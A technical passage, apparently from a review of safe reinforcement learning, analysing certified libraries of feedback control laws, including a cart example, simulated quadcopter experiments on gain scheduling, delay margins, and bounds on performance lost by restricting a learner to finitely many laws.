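Random sampling needs no such limit and works in any number of dimensions, but it supports a weaker claim. If 1,000 randomly chosen states all meet the condition, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.3% of the set. This does not establish forward invariance, because the system may pass through that 0.3% on every run.

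### Learned certificates

Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate future danger from experience, without a model of the system. They give every state a score s between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when the state is safe. For a given policy they then define a function F by

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x))F(next state)

In the simplest case, s is 1 in every unsafe state, and F equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is zero if there is never a violation.

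For a deterministic system and policy, Hao and colleagues prove that F(x) = 0 exactly when the policy keeps the system safe forever from x. They also prove that the set of these states is forward invariant. Neither proof requires a model, because both follow from the definition of F.

The learner, however, has only a neural approximation of F, and it uses a smoothed score that is slightly above zero in safe states. Hao and colleagues therefore replace the condition F = 0 with F ≤ c for some small c, but the invariance proof does not cover this larger set. While the system is safe, s is 0 and the equation becomes F(next state) = F(x)/γ, so F grows at every step if a violation lies ahead. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, F doubles in 69 steps, and a system that starts at F = 0.005 leaves the set F ≤ 0.01 after about seven seconds. A violation more than 458 steps away adds less than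 0.01 to F, and a network with errors of that size cannot reliably detect it.

In an experiment on a braking task with two variables, the learned boundary closely followed the true one except in regions the learner had rarely visited, and the runs from all 15 test starting points ended safely. In four simulated navigation tasks, between 0.3% and 4.9% of episodes late in training had a violation, while several competing methods exceeded 40% on some of the tasks. The function is evidently a useful warning signal, but the learners using it were still breaking their constraints at the end of training.

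### From the model to the machine

The proof for the cart assumes that the controller recalculates the force continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals and holds it constant in between. After a time t, the position is p + vt + ut²/2 and the speed is v + ut, with u fixed at the start of the interval. Substituting these into V shows that V stays at or below its starting value for up to 0.48 seconds under either law. The ellipse is therefore forward invariant if the computer updates the force at least every 0.48 seconds. If the interval exceeds half a second, the stiff law is unstable even without switching.

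Limits on the motor matter more in this example. Inside the ellipse, the soft law requires forces of up to 3.6 and the stiff law up to 6.9. If the motor can deliver only 1, the designer could shrink the ellipse until neither law reaches the limit, but it would then cover just 1.4% of the box. Calculating V' directly with the limited force allows V ≤ 0.68, which covers about 15% of the box. The largest control-invariant set for this motor covers 67%. Most of the lost coverage comes from the choice of laws and of V, so a designer could recover some of it with a better library.

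Sensors add another error. If the measured position is off by e and the measured speed by f, the soft law's force is off by e + 2f and the stiff law's by 4e + 4f. The proof can treat these force errors as disturbances. A speed error of 0.16 uses up the soft law's margin of 0.32, leaving none for wind. The stiff law amplifies the speed error twice as much but tolerates an error of 0.84, because it lowers V much faster. A wrong measurement may also lead the learner to pick a different law, but this does no harm because the proof covers every choice.

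The proof also doesn't cover quantities missing from the state. Suppose the cart's motor overheats if the learner uses the stiff law for too long. The motor can then burn out while the cart is still inside its ellipse. The designer can add the temperature as a third variable, with its own equation and limit, and repeat the check. Each added variable increases the computation the check requires, and for some hazards, such as a person stepping onto the track, nobody has a reliable equation.

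### What safe runs can show

Runs on the real machine include all of these effects, but they give weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a controller completes 40 independent runs without failure. If each run fails with probability f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)⁴⁰, which equals 5% when f is 7.2%. At 95% confidence, the runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
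|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The calculation assumes that every run uses the same policy under the same conditions. A learner changes its policy as it trains, so 40 clean training runs may come from 40 different policies and provide little evidence about the next policy. A change in conditions, such as stronger wind, also makes the earlier runs less relevant.

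The designer can learn more from the same runs by using them to test the proof's assumptions. After each decision, a program can compare the cart's actual acceleration with the model's prediction and record the difference. At ten decisions a second, 40 runs of one minute each give 24,000 measurements of the disturbance. These measurements are not independent, and a larger gust may still come. But a single value of 0.4 would show that the bound of 0.295 is wrong, even if every run ended safely.

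## The quadcopter experiments of 2026

### The task and the learner

Tsai and colleagues tested restricted learners on much the same task in April and September 2026. A simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter has to follow a smooth planned path to a nearby point for five seconds, then hover there until the run ends at ten seconds.

The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every available action. Each action is a list of 14 gains, which a fixed formula uses to compute thrust and torque.

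The recipe for the gain lists appears in *Deep Q-Learning-Based Gain Scheduling for Nonlinear Quadcopter Dynamics* (Rastgoftar and Zahed, 2026), a March paper from the same group. It starts from a nominal law and makes it faster or slower. The printed gain bounds fit this nominal law for one horizontal direction:

e'''' = −24e − 50e' − 35e'' − 10e'''

where e is the position error and each prime means one more rate of change. Under this law, the error fades as a mix of exp(−t), exp(−2t), exp(−3t) and exp(−4t). To run the law at speed s, the designer multiplies all four rates by s, which multiplies the gain on position by s⁴. A speed of 1.2 roughly doubles that gain, and a speed of 1.6 makes it 6.6 times as large.

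### Four ways of choosing among the same gains

In April, Tsai and colleagues compared four rules for choosing from one table of gains. The greedy rule always took the action that the trained network rated highest. The second rule took a random action 10% of the time, the third did so 30% of the time, and the last always chose at random. Each rule flew 40 runs.

| Rule | Average total reward | Average switches per run | Largest pitch angle in any run |
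|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1872.67 | 26.80 | 18.0° |
| 10% random | −1913.58 | 206.33 | 18.0° |
| 30% random | −2143.43 | 514.78 | 18.3° |
| Always random | −2352.84 | 987.30 | 18.8° |

No run ended unsafely under any rule. The largest pitch angles hardly differ between rules, but the rewards do, which fits the claim that the library determines safety and the learner determines performance. Part of the difference in reward arises because the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each change of gains. Forty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% under each rule.

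The April paper keeps a dwell time, a minimum interval between gain changes, which Rastgoftar and Zahed had imposed because rapid switching might destabilise the quadcopter. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument, and the random runs can't have used a dwell time longer than a single step. Picking at random at every step from 81 gain lists, the size of the September library, would change the gains about 987 times in a 1,000-step run. A dwell time therefore can't explain the random rule's clean record. That record is still weak evidence about switching, because random changes largely average out.

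The other is a penalty in the reward. Tsai and colleagues argue that a certified library makes safety penalties unnecessary, yet their April reward includes large penalties for runs that leave the admissible states. A companion paper, *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), does the same. If the library keeps every run inside the limits, the penalty never applies. It cannot explain the results of the random rule, which uses nothing the network learned. But it could have influenced the other three rules if any training runs broke a limit, and the April paper does not report how many did.

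### Certified gains and runs near the boundary

The September experiment had no safety penalty. Tsai and colleagues ran it in the physics simulator MuJoCo and gave the quadcopter a path about 1.15 metres long. The quadcopter had to come within 10 cm of the target, at no more than 0.2 m/s, within 3.66 seconds.

The certified library's 81 gain lists combine three speeds in each direction of motion (0.8, 1 and 1.2 times nominal) with three settings for the heading. The program that searches for a common matrix P also returns a margin, which is positive if one P works for every law. The margin for this library is only 0.00607, but any positive value is enough for the certificate, and the figure depends on how the program scales P.

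The network first learned to imitate a hand-designed teacher. Tsai and colleagues then trained it five times, each with a different random seed and 60,000 interactions. If an interaction is one decision, lasting a tenth of a second, each training run covered 100 minutes of simulated flight. They froze the five policies before testing them on 40 new starting conditions.

Those starting conditions were easy, with V at most 0.11% of the certified level ρ. Since V grows with the square of the errors, the initial errors were at most 3.4% as large as errors in the same direction that would put the quadcopter on the boundary of the certified region. Staying inside the region from such a start provides little evidence about whether the certificate holds.

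Tsai and colleagues therefore added 700 runs that began at 5, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of ρ. They constructed 20 starting states at each level and flew from each one with the fixed middle law, the five trained policies and random switching. V never exceeded ρ, no motor reached its limit, and the largest tilt was about 36 degrees. These runs are a much better test of the proof, although they share only 100 starting states. They also check whether the formula that converts gains into thrust and torque works well enough at large errors, which the linear proof leaves open. Tsai and colleagues note that the sampled runs do not prove this for the whole certified set.

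Neither paper reports safety counts from training. The closest substitutes are the flights with random choices, which involve far more exploration than flights by a learner whose exploration rate falls from 10% to 1%.

### What the learner gained

The fixed law used for comparison runs every direction at its nominal speed. The fixed law and the learner both met the deadline in every nominal run. The learner reduced the hover error, the root-mean-square distance from the target after arrival, by 17.93%, from 13.3 to 10.9 mm (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.2 to 2.6 mm). It also arrived 9 milliseconds earlier.

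The improvement is consistent across runs but small in absolute terms. Tsai and colleagues chose the middle law in advance, not because it hovered best, so a faster fixed law might have done as well as the learner. Comparing the learner with the best of the 81 fixed laws would show how much of the improvement comes from changing gains during flight.

In another test, they made the trained policies hold each choice for longer, without retraining them, in 40 fresh scenarios:

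| Minimum hold | Reduction in hover error against the fixed law | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 18.65% | baseline |
| 0.20 s | 16.59% | 46% fewer switches |
| 0.50 s | substantially smaller | fewer still |

A designer can therefore halve the switching with little downside. This hold matters for performance and wear, not for stability as in the March paper.

### A wider library without a common certificate

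Tsai and colleagues tested whether the certificate matters in practice by training another learner on the wider library. Each of the library's 81 laws is stable, but no common P is known for them. The library uses speeds of 0.6, 1 and 1.6 times nominal, and the search for a common P returned a margin of −0.0000156.

The eigenvalue test for pairs of laws suggests that a value so close to zero is not a numerical accident. For the nominal horizontal law above, run at speeds 0.6 and 1.6, the product of the two matrices has negative real eigenvalues of about −1.8 and −14.2. If the September library uses the nominal law from March, then no P can work for the whole library. The slowest decay rate that Tsai and colleagues report for the wider library, 0.6, fits that assumption. Even without a common P, the library may still be stable under free switching.

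In nominal runs, the learner with the wider library was safe and on time every time despite the lack of a certificate, and it hovered more accurately than the fixed law. Results differed visibly between the libraries only when Tsai and colleagues changed the conditions. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that were safe, then the percentage that met the deadline. There were 40 runs per condition for the fixed law and 200 for each learner.

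| Condition | Fixed middle law | Learner, certified library | Learner, wider library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
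| Joint condition | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The joint condition combines the modelling errors, the noise and the delay with a wind of 1.5 m/s. With a delay of 100 ms, no policy stayed safe, whichever library it used.

"Safe" has a looser meaning in these experiments than in the proof. A run counts as safe if the quadcopter stays at least 15 cm above the ground, within 6 metres sideways and below a tilt of about 60 degrees. The quadcopter can therefore miss its target by several metres on a 1.15-metre path and still count as safe.

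### Why the wider library failed with a delay

The striking contrast at 60 ms can't be a direct effect of the certificate, which assumes no delay. A simpler explanation is that the wider library contains faster control laws.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, attribute delays in quadcopters to communication, limited processing power and the structure of the software. They call the longest delay a controller can tolerate its delay margin. Faster controllers generally have smaller margins. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) notes that small, agile aircraft are more sensitive to delay because they need a higher control bandwidth, meaning they must respond to faster changes.

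In the linear model, a law at speed s with a delay τ behaves like the nominal law with a delay of s × τ. A delay of 60 ms at speed 1.6 is therefore equivalent to 96 ms at nominal speed, compared with 72 ms for the fastest certified law. Solving the delayed equations with the nominal laws from March gives these margins for a single law that never changes:

| Direction | Speed 0.8 | Speed 1 | Speed 1.2 | Speed 1.6 |
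|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, x | 151 ms | 121 ms | 101 ms | 76 ms |
| Horizontal, y | 125 ms | 100 ms | 84 ms | 63 ms |
| Vertical | 107 ms | 86 ms | 71 ms | 54 ms |

The simulated controller also holds each command for 20 ms, which adds the equivalent of roughly 10 ms of delay. With a sensing delay of 60 ms, the total is about 70 ms. The fastest certified vertical law can just tolerate that, but the wider library's fastest laws fail vertically and in one horizontal direction. With a sensing delay of 100 ms, the total is about 110 ms, which is too long for every vertical law in the certified library, even the slowest. This rough calculation ignores the nonlinear part of the controller, but it reproduces the observed pattern without any switching.

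The timing of the failures supports the same conclusion. With the 60 ms delay, the learner with the wider library met the deadline in 81.5% of runs but stayed safe in only 2%, so most runs became unsafe after the quadcopter had arrived. An oscillation that grows while the quadcopter hovers would produce this pattern. Tsai and colleagues selected law number 80 as a "steady" law for the wider library. If they numbered the laws from 0 in order of increasing speed, with the middle law at number 40, then law 80 is the fastest in every direction. A learner that hovered with it would lose control in the delay test even if it never switched laws.

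Testing two more libraries could separate the effect of speed from that of certification. The first would have speeds of 1.07, 1.33 and 1.6. These have the same ratios as the speeds in the certified library, so a rescaled P certifies them, but the fastest laws are as fast as the fastest in the wider library. The second would have speeds of 0.45, 0.75 and 1.2, which have no common P but are no faster than the fastest certified laws. If delay alone causes the failures, the first library should fail at 60 ms and the second should not. A simpler check would be to fly each of the wider library's laws alone.

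The certificate may still have helped indirectly. Requiring a common P limits the ratio between the speeds of the fastest and slowest laws, and if the middle speed is fixed, this also limits how aggressive the fastest law can be. But a designer who wants tolerance to delay has to check for it separately.

### Wind and modelling errors

In 2 m/s wind, the certified learner met the deadline in 82% of runs, while the fixed law and the learner with the wider library never missed it. The planned path slows to 0.2 m/s at almost exactly the deadline, so a few hundredths of a second can decide whether a run counts as on time. After arriving, the certified learner had an average error of 9.9 cm, compared with 12.5 cm for the other two, but its average excludes the runs that never settled at the target.

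No policy became physically unsafe in winds of up to 3 m/s, but none met the deadline at 3 m/s. Every run also stayed safe when the assumed mass, inertia and motor strength were wrong, but the certified learner met the deadline in only 22.5% of runs and the fixed law in 20%. Among the runs that settled in this condition, the learner's hover error was 5.0 cm, compared with 3.9 cm for the fixed law.

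### The missing comparisons

Neither paper tests a learner that chooses thrusts freely and relies on a penalty for safety. The experiments compare ways of choosing from a library and compare one library with another, so they cannot show how many crashes the restriction prevents or how much it reduces performance compared with the penalty design.

Neither paper reports flights of a real vehicle either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports experiments on real multicopters, in which a filter corrects the learner's unsafe actions. An intermediate step between simulation and flight is to run the controller inside real autopilot software connected to a simulated aircraft, as Dao, Le and Nguyen (2026) did in *Actuator-Aware Observer Inputs for Cascade ADRC of Quadrotors*. In their main simulations, two new controllers had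 less than a third of the position error of a standard one but tolerated less unmodelled delay and rotor lag. Accuracy under nominal conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well a quadcopter will cope with delay.

Rotor lag also matters for the certified library, because its nominal model assumes that the motors deliver the commanded torque instantly. Dao and colleagues assume that real rotors respond with a time constant of 30 ms, which acts much like a 30 ms delay. The fastest certified vertical law has a margin of 71 ms, so this lag and the 20 ms hold would leave only about 30 ms for sensing and computing.

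## What a finite set of feedback laws gives up

The quadcopter experiments do not establish how much the restriction reduces performance. Perkins and Barto acknowledged in 2002 that it may exclude better behaviour. The loss of performance has three sources, and a designer can reduce each in a different way.

### Lost states, lost behaviour and lost laws

Take a starting state inside the certified set. Let J be the highest expected total reward that any policy in a given group can earn from there:

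- J_safe: all policies that keep the system in the safe set forever
- J_set: those that also keep it in the certified set
- J_cand: those that do so using only the laws the designer has drafted as candidates
- J_lib: policies that use only the candidates left after certification

Each group contains the next, so the total loss is a sum of three differences, none of them negative:

J_safe − J_lib = (J_safe − J_set) + (J_set − J_cand) + (J_cand − J_lib)

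A controller limited to a finite set of feedback laws loses three things. The first is the states outside the certified set, which the best safe route may pass through and where the system cannot start with a guarantee of safety. The second is behaviour that no sequence of the candidate laws can produce. The third is the laws that the designer discards because they share no certificate with the others.

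*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching result for its certified class. The best certified policy earns at most as much as the best safe policy, and exactly as much if the class contains an optimal safe policy. The theorem does not quantify the gap, but the paper's experiments show how much performance can suffer when the certified set excludes safe states. This set consists of the states from which a backup controller can safely reach a small certified region within a fixed time, so a better backup enlarges it. In simulation, a vehicle had to stay in its lane while following a path that deliberately left it. Replacing a hand-designed backup with a trained one enlarged the recoverable region by about 40% and reduced the sideways error by 45%. On a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling, the recoverable share of the relevant states rose from 60% to 84%, and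 the position error fell by 56%. Both tasks push the machine to the edge of the safe set, where excluding states matters most.

These losses are partly avoidable. In a separate test with a longer backup time, the learned set for the vehicle, which has only three state variables, covered 98.18% of the largest control-invariant set, as computed numerically at one speed. But the cart's ellipse covered less than a quarter of the largest control-invariant set with a force limit of 1.

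### The cart's fastest run

The cart shows how losing behaviours can reduce performance. It starts at rest at p = −0.8 and has to come within 0.04 of the middle, which is 5% of its starting distance, and stay there. Under the stiff law, u = −4p − 4v, the remaining distance after t seconds is 0.8(1 + 2t)exp(−2t), which falls to 0.04 after 2.37 seconds. The force is largest at the start, when it is 3.2.

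A controller that may choose any force up to 3.2 can push at full strength for half a second and then brake at full strength for another half second. This brings the cart to rest at p = 0 after 1.0 second, the shortest time possible with this force limit. Throughout the run, V = 4p² + 2pv + v² never exceeds its starting value of 2.56, so the cart stays inside the certified ellipse V ≤ 3. Excluding the states outside the ellipse therefore doesn't slow the fastest run from this start.

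| Controller | Time to come within 5% and stay there |
|---|---|
| Soft law alone | 4.74 s |
| Stiff law alone | 2.37 s |
| Best switching between soft and stiff | 2.34 s |
| Full force one way, then the other | 0.84 s |

Switching between the two laws closes only about 2% of the gap. To arrive as early as possible, the learner should always pick whichever law pushes harder toward the middle or brakes less. This is the stiff law until the speed reaches 1.5 times the remaining distance, and the soft law from then on. The switch happens after 1.5 seconds, when little of the journey is left.

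Both laws brake far too early. After a quarter of a second of full force, the cart is at p = −0.7 with a speed of 0.8. The free controller is still pushing with a force of 3.2, but in that state the stiff law would brake with 0.4 and the soft law with 0.9.

The certificate also rules out an exact copy of the fast run. During the push, V falls to 1.36 and then rises to 1.92 before the braking starts. The rise is harmless because safety requires only that V stay at or below 3, but the certificate requires every law in the library to lower V in every state.

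Most of the loss nevertheless comes from the choice of laws. For example, the designer could add a third law with less damping, u = −4p − 1.5v. Under this law, V changes at the rate −8p² − 3pv − v², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the law shares the certificate of the other two. If the learner uses it for 0.7 seconds and then switches to the stiff law, the cart comes within 5% after 1.24 seconds, and the force never exceeds 3.2. Adding this one law closes almost three quarters of the remaining gap. The new law also tolerates a wind of 0.82 before V can rise on the edge of the ellipse, compared with 0.32 for the soft law, so the certified set stays as robust as before. A designer who tested laws one at a time would probably reject the new law, because on its own it would make the cart swing back and forth for more than three seconds.

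### Laws that share no certificate

For the cart, we can calculate which laws the designer has to leave out. A law u = −ap − bv lowers V everywhere, and so fits the existing ellipse, exactly when b is greater than 1 and both of these conditions hold:

√a + √(b − 1) > √3 and |√a − √(b − 1)| < √3

The laws u = −s²p − 2sv bring the cart to rest without oscillation at a rate s. The soft law has s = 1 and the stiff law has s = 2. Every law with a rate from 0.88 to 4.58 meets the two conditions for the ellipse. A faster law needs a different matrix P, which changes the certified set, so a designer can sometimes recover a lost law by giving up some certified states. By the eigenvalue test for pairs, no P works for both the soft law and a law with a rate of 5.83 or more. The designer then has to drop one of them, use another kind of certificate or impose a dwell time.

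How much it matters that the fast laws are excluded depends on the motor. Doubling the rate halves the settling time but quadruples the force at the start. With a peak force of 3.2, the cart could not use those laws from p = −0.8 anyway. With a much stronger motor, they might be the most valuable laws in the library. The same problem arises with the quadcopter's wider library of 81 laws, for which Tsai and colleagues found no common P.

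### How the library grows

A designer can reduce lost behaviour by adding laws, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Rastgoftar and Zahed define the quadcopter's library as a finite selection from all combinations of 14 gains. With three values for each gain, there are

3¹⁴ = 4,782,969

combinations. Two values per gain would give 16,384, and five would give about 6.1 billion.

Using the full set of laws would first make learning harder. The September network of Tsai and colleagues has one output for each law and 256 units in the layer before it. That takes about 21,000 connections to the output layer for 81 laws, and would take 1.2 billion for the full set. Each training run had 60,000 interactions, an average of 741 for each of the 81 laws. With the full set, 60,000 interactions would cover at most 1.3% of the laws, once each.

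Certification is easier because the gains act separately on the three directions of motion and the heading. Each direction has four gains with 81 possible combinations, and the heading has nine combinations. The designer can therefore check 3 × 81 + 9 = 252 small matrix inequalities instead of nearly five million large ones. A learner could also make four separate choices, one for each direction and one for the heading, instead of a single joint choice.

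However, many of these combinations may not be worth certifying. With the nominal horizontal law from March and speeds between 0.8 and 1.2, the position gain ranges from 9.8 to 49.8. Combining the largest position gain with the smallest velocity and acceleration gains (25.6 and 22.4) and the largest jerk gain (12) gives an unstable law. Tsai and colleagues avoid such combinations by scaling all four gains of a direction together, so their library has only 81 laws.

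### Bounds on the value lost

Saldi, Linder and Yüksel (2013), in *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the loss from replacing a continuous range of actions with k well-spread ones. If an action consists of d numbers, the total discounted cost rises by at most

K × (1/k)^(1/d)

with a constant K that does not depend on k. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The original actions form a closed and bounded set.
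- The cost of a step is bounded and changes by at most K₁ per unit change in the action.
- The probabilities of the next state change by at most K₂ per unit change in the action, measured by total variation, which compares the probabilities of all sets of states.

To prove this, Saldi and colleagues take any policy for the original problem, such as an optimal one, and round each of its actions to the nearest of the k available actions. If those k actions are well spread, rounding changes an action by at most a constant times (1/k)^(1/d). Each rounding slightly shifts the probabilities of later states. These shifts add up over time, but discounting keeps their total effect finite.

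The bound shrinks slowly when d, the number of components in an action, is large. Halving it takes twice as many actions if d = 1, 16 times as many if d = 4, and 16,384 times as many if d = 14.

The constant K can also be very large. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, and K₁, K₂ and the rounding constant all equal to 1, K is about 19,800. The total cost cannot exceed 100 in this case, so the bound is uninformative until k^(1/d) exceeds 198. That requires 199 actions for a single force and about 10³² for 14 gains, so the theorem does not show that a library of 81 laws is good enough.

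A better proof cannot improve the rate in general. Saldi and colleagues give an example in which the cost is the distance between the action and a randomly disturbed state. The best policy copies the state and has zero cost, while any policy with k actions has a cost of at least a constant times (1/k)^(1/d). The example allows unbounded actions and costs, so it lies slightly outside the theorem's assumptions, but it shows why finely varying behaviour is hard to reproduce with a small number of actions.

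The assumption about probabilities excludes the cart without wind, because two slightly different forces take it to two different states with certainty, and these outcomes are completely different in total variation however close the states are. Random disturbances with a smooth distribution, such as Gaussian noise, can make the assumption hold. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) assumes only a weaker kind of continuity, which the cart satisfies, and shows that the loss still tends to zero as actions are added. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) uses the same approach for systems whose state the controller cannot fully observe. A designer cannot tell from this kind of convergence how many actions are enough.

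When the actions are feedback laws, these results compare the library with a learner that may choose any gains in the same range. They cover only part of the lost behaviour, because the best safe policy may not correspond to any choice of gains. Which actions the library contains matters more than how many. Two constant forces, 3.2 and −3.2, are enough for the cart's fastest run, but no bounded set is forward invariant under either.

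A second kind of bound applies to sub-policies that the learner follows for several steps. Researchers call such a sub-policy an option, or a macro-action if it is a short sequence of actions. Suppose that in every state, the library contains a law that the learner could use once, and then act optimally, at a loss of at most κ. A learner that always picks such a law loses at most L in total, where L ≤ κ + γL, and therefore

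L ≤ κ/(1 − γ)

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most 1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) uses a bound of this form from earlier work by Abel and colleagues, dividing a limit on the loss from one option by 1 − γ. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives four conditions under which a set of options has a bounded loss. Three apply to any problem with finitely many states and actions, and the fourth applies only to problems with a goal.

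This bound is more useful for building a library, because κ depends on the state in which the library does worst. Adding a law lowers κ only if it helps in that state, so ten more laws similar to the stiff one might not lower it at all. Collecting more data does not help either if the right law is missing. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) warns that a planner limited to macro-actions can stay substantially below the optimum even with many samples.

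### Learning with fewer choices

A loss against the best safe policy matters only if the learner would otherwise have found that policy. In Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiments, the freest learner was 2.3 seconds faster than the restricted one in the final tests. But over the last 1,000 learning trials, while both were still exploring, the restricted learner was faster, averaging 21.2 seconds per trial compared with 22.3. The freest learner also averaged 317 seconds per trial over its first ten learning trials, compared with 25.4 for the restricted one. If it were 2.3 seconds faster per trial, it would need almost 1,300 trials without exploration to make up the time lost in those ten alone.

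*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares certified learners directly with penalties, using ten training runs per learner and 1,000 test episodes per trained policy. The certified learners in the table choose continuous actions, which a safety layer corrects, rather than selecting from a finite library of feedback laws.

| Learner | Lane task: safe episodes | Lane task: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
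|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Certified, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Certified, trained backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high-penalty learner was free to choose any action, so it could have matched the best certified learner, but its errors were about twice as large. The experiment tested only two penalty sizes, and another size might have done better. The advantage of certified learners also depends on how their actions are restricted. With the hand-designed backup, the certified learner was only slightly better than the high-penalty learner on the lane task, and its average error was larger than the high-penalty learner's on the quadrotor.

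Theory also gives cases in which a restriction speeds up learning. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) studies a learner searching for a target on a grid of d by d cells. The learner can choose a direction and move up to m cells, instead of one cell at a time. With m near √d, the ratio of its regret (the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy) to that of a single-step learner shrinks in proportion to d^(−1/4). A grid 16 times as wide therefore halves the ratio. These longer moves, called options, help because they preserve the best achievable average reward and barely lengthen the longest trip between two cells. If the options excluded the best route, the learner would lose reward at every step, however quickly it mastered them.

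A short list of laws can also make a policy easier to inspect. The cart's best policy with two laws is to use the stiff law until the speed reaches 1.5 times the remaining distance, then switch to the soft law. An engineer can draw this on a plane and check it. A policy with 81 laws and 14 errors can't be drawn this way, but a log of the chosen laws is still easier to read than a log of motor commands.

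### Regret and the number of laws

Regret bounds show more exactly how the number of laws affects learning. In *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that has no model of the system and must choose among N controllers during a single run, without resets. Some of the controllers may be unstable, and these are not identified in advance.

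Their algorithm picks a controller at random, favouring those with low costs so far, and keeps it for a batch of steps. At every step it checks whether the state is within a bound that a stable controller would respect. If not, it permanently removes the controller and picks another. Over T steps, the expected regret is at most of the order of

N^(1/3) T^(2/3) + exp(O(M))

up to a logarithmic factor, for T ≥ N. Here regret is the extra cost compared with using the best stable controller from the start, and M is the number of controllers that fail the stability condition. The theorem assumes that at least one controller is stable in a strong sense, with known constants, and that the system and costs do not change too abruptly with the state and input.

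The first term grows only with the cube root of N. Per step it is (N/T)^(1/3), so doubling the number of laws doubles the experience needed to reach the same average regret. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.1 takes 81,000 decisions with 81 laws, or a little over two hours at ten decisions a second. With all 4,782,969 combinations of gains, it takes about 15 years. Li and colleagues note that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the related bandit problem, where earlier choices affect present losses. They expect the same to hold for control but have not proved it.

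The second term grows exponentially with M, the number of bad controllers, because the learner has to try each one to discover that it is bad, and each trial can multiply the state. If each doubles it, ten in a row multiply it by 1,024. The algorithm guarantees that the state stays bounded, but a bound this large does not keep a drone inside a safe set. If every law in the library has passed certification with a common P, they all satisfy the stability condition in the nominal model with the same constants, so M is zero and the exponential term no longer grows with the library.

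Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in 100 simulated runs on a planar quadrotor with 81 candidate controllers. A standard bandit algorithm without the stability check produced large spikes in the flight path. Another method, which keeps the first controller that appears stable, did better at the start, but its regret grew steadily because it never searched for a better controller.

Together, the two kinds of bound give a rough guide to how many laws a designer should use. If the laws differ in d gains and the cost changes smoothly with them, the loss from using a coarse library of k laws shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/d). The average regret grows in proportion to (k/T)^(1/3), where T is the amount of experience. To halve both, the designer needs 2^d times as many laws and 2^(d+3) times as much experience. That is 16 times the experience for one gain, 128 for four and 131,072 for 14. With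 limited flight time, a designer would do better to vary a few well-chosen combinations of gains than to vary each gain separately.

However, this regret bound compares the learner with the best single controller, so it doesn't account for the benefit of switching between laws as the state changes. For the cart with three laws, a learner that always uses the best single law has zero regret but takes 2.37 seconds, while the policy that switches once takes 1.24 seconds.

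## Larger policy classes that keep the set invariant

A learner that picks from a library of control laws has to try each one, and it cannot apply forces between those the laws prescribe. The proof of invariance does not require either restriction and extends to policy classes with infinitely many members.

### Mixtures of certified gains

Write the cart's equations as z' = (A₀ − BK)z, where K holds the two gains. For a fixed P, the expression AᵀP + PA is then linear in K, apart from a constant. Suppose that the gains K₁, …, K_N all meet the condition with the same P and Q. Mix them with weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. The mixed law has A = Σ wᵢAᵢ, so

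AᵀP + PA = Σ wᵢ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ) ≤ −Q

and the mixture meets the condition too. The weights may also change with the state. V does not depend on them, so its rate of change in a state depends only on the force applied there.

Take the average of the cart's soft and stiff laws, u = −2.5p − 3v. Under this law

V' = −5p² − 3pv − 4v²

which is the average of the rates under the two laws. It is at most −2.9(p² + v²), well below the −(p² + v²) that the proof requires.

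A neural network can therefore output one number per law, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights. Every setting of the network's parameters gives a safe policy. At p = 0.5 and v = 0, the learner can apply any force from −2 to −0.5, while the library offered only −2 and −0.5. The learner needs an algorithm for continuous actions, since a deep Q-network chooses from a list of actions.

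The quadcopter's gains also enter its error equations linearly, so the September proof covers every mixture of the 81 certified gain lists. However, mixing the laws for two speeds gives somewhat different gains from the law for a speed between them. With the nominal law from March, averaging the gains for speeds 0.8 and 1.2 gives a position gain of 29.8, compared with 24 at speed 1. Mixing doesn't help with laws that lack a common P, because a learner can still switch freely between them by putting all the weight on one law at a time.

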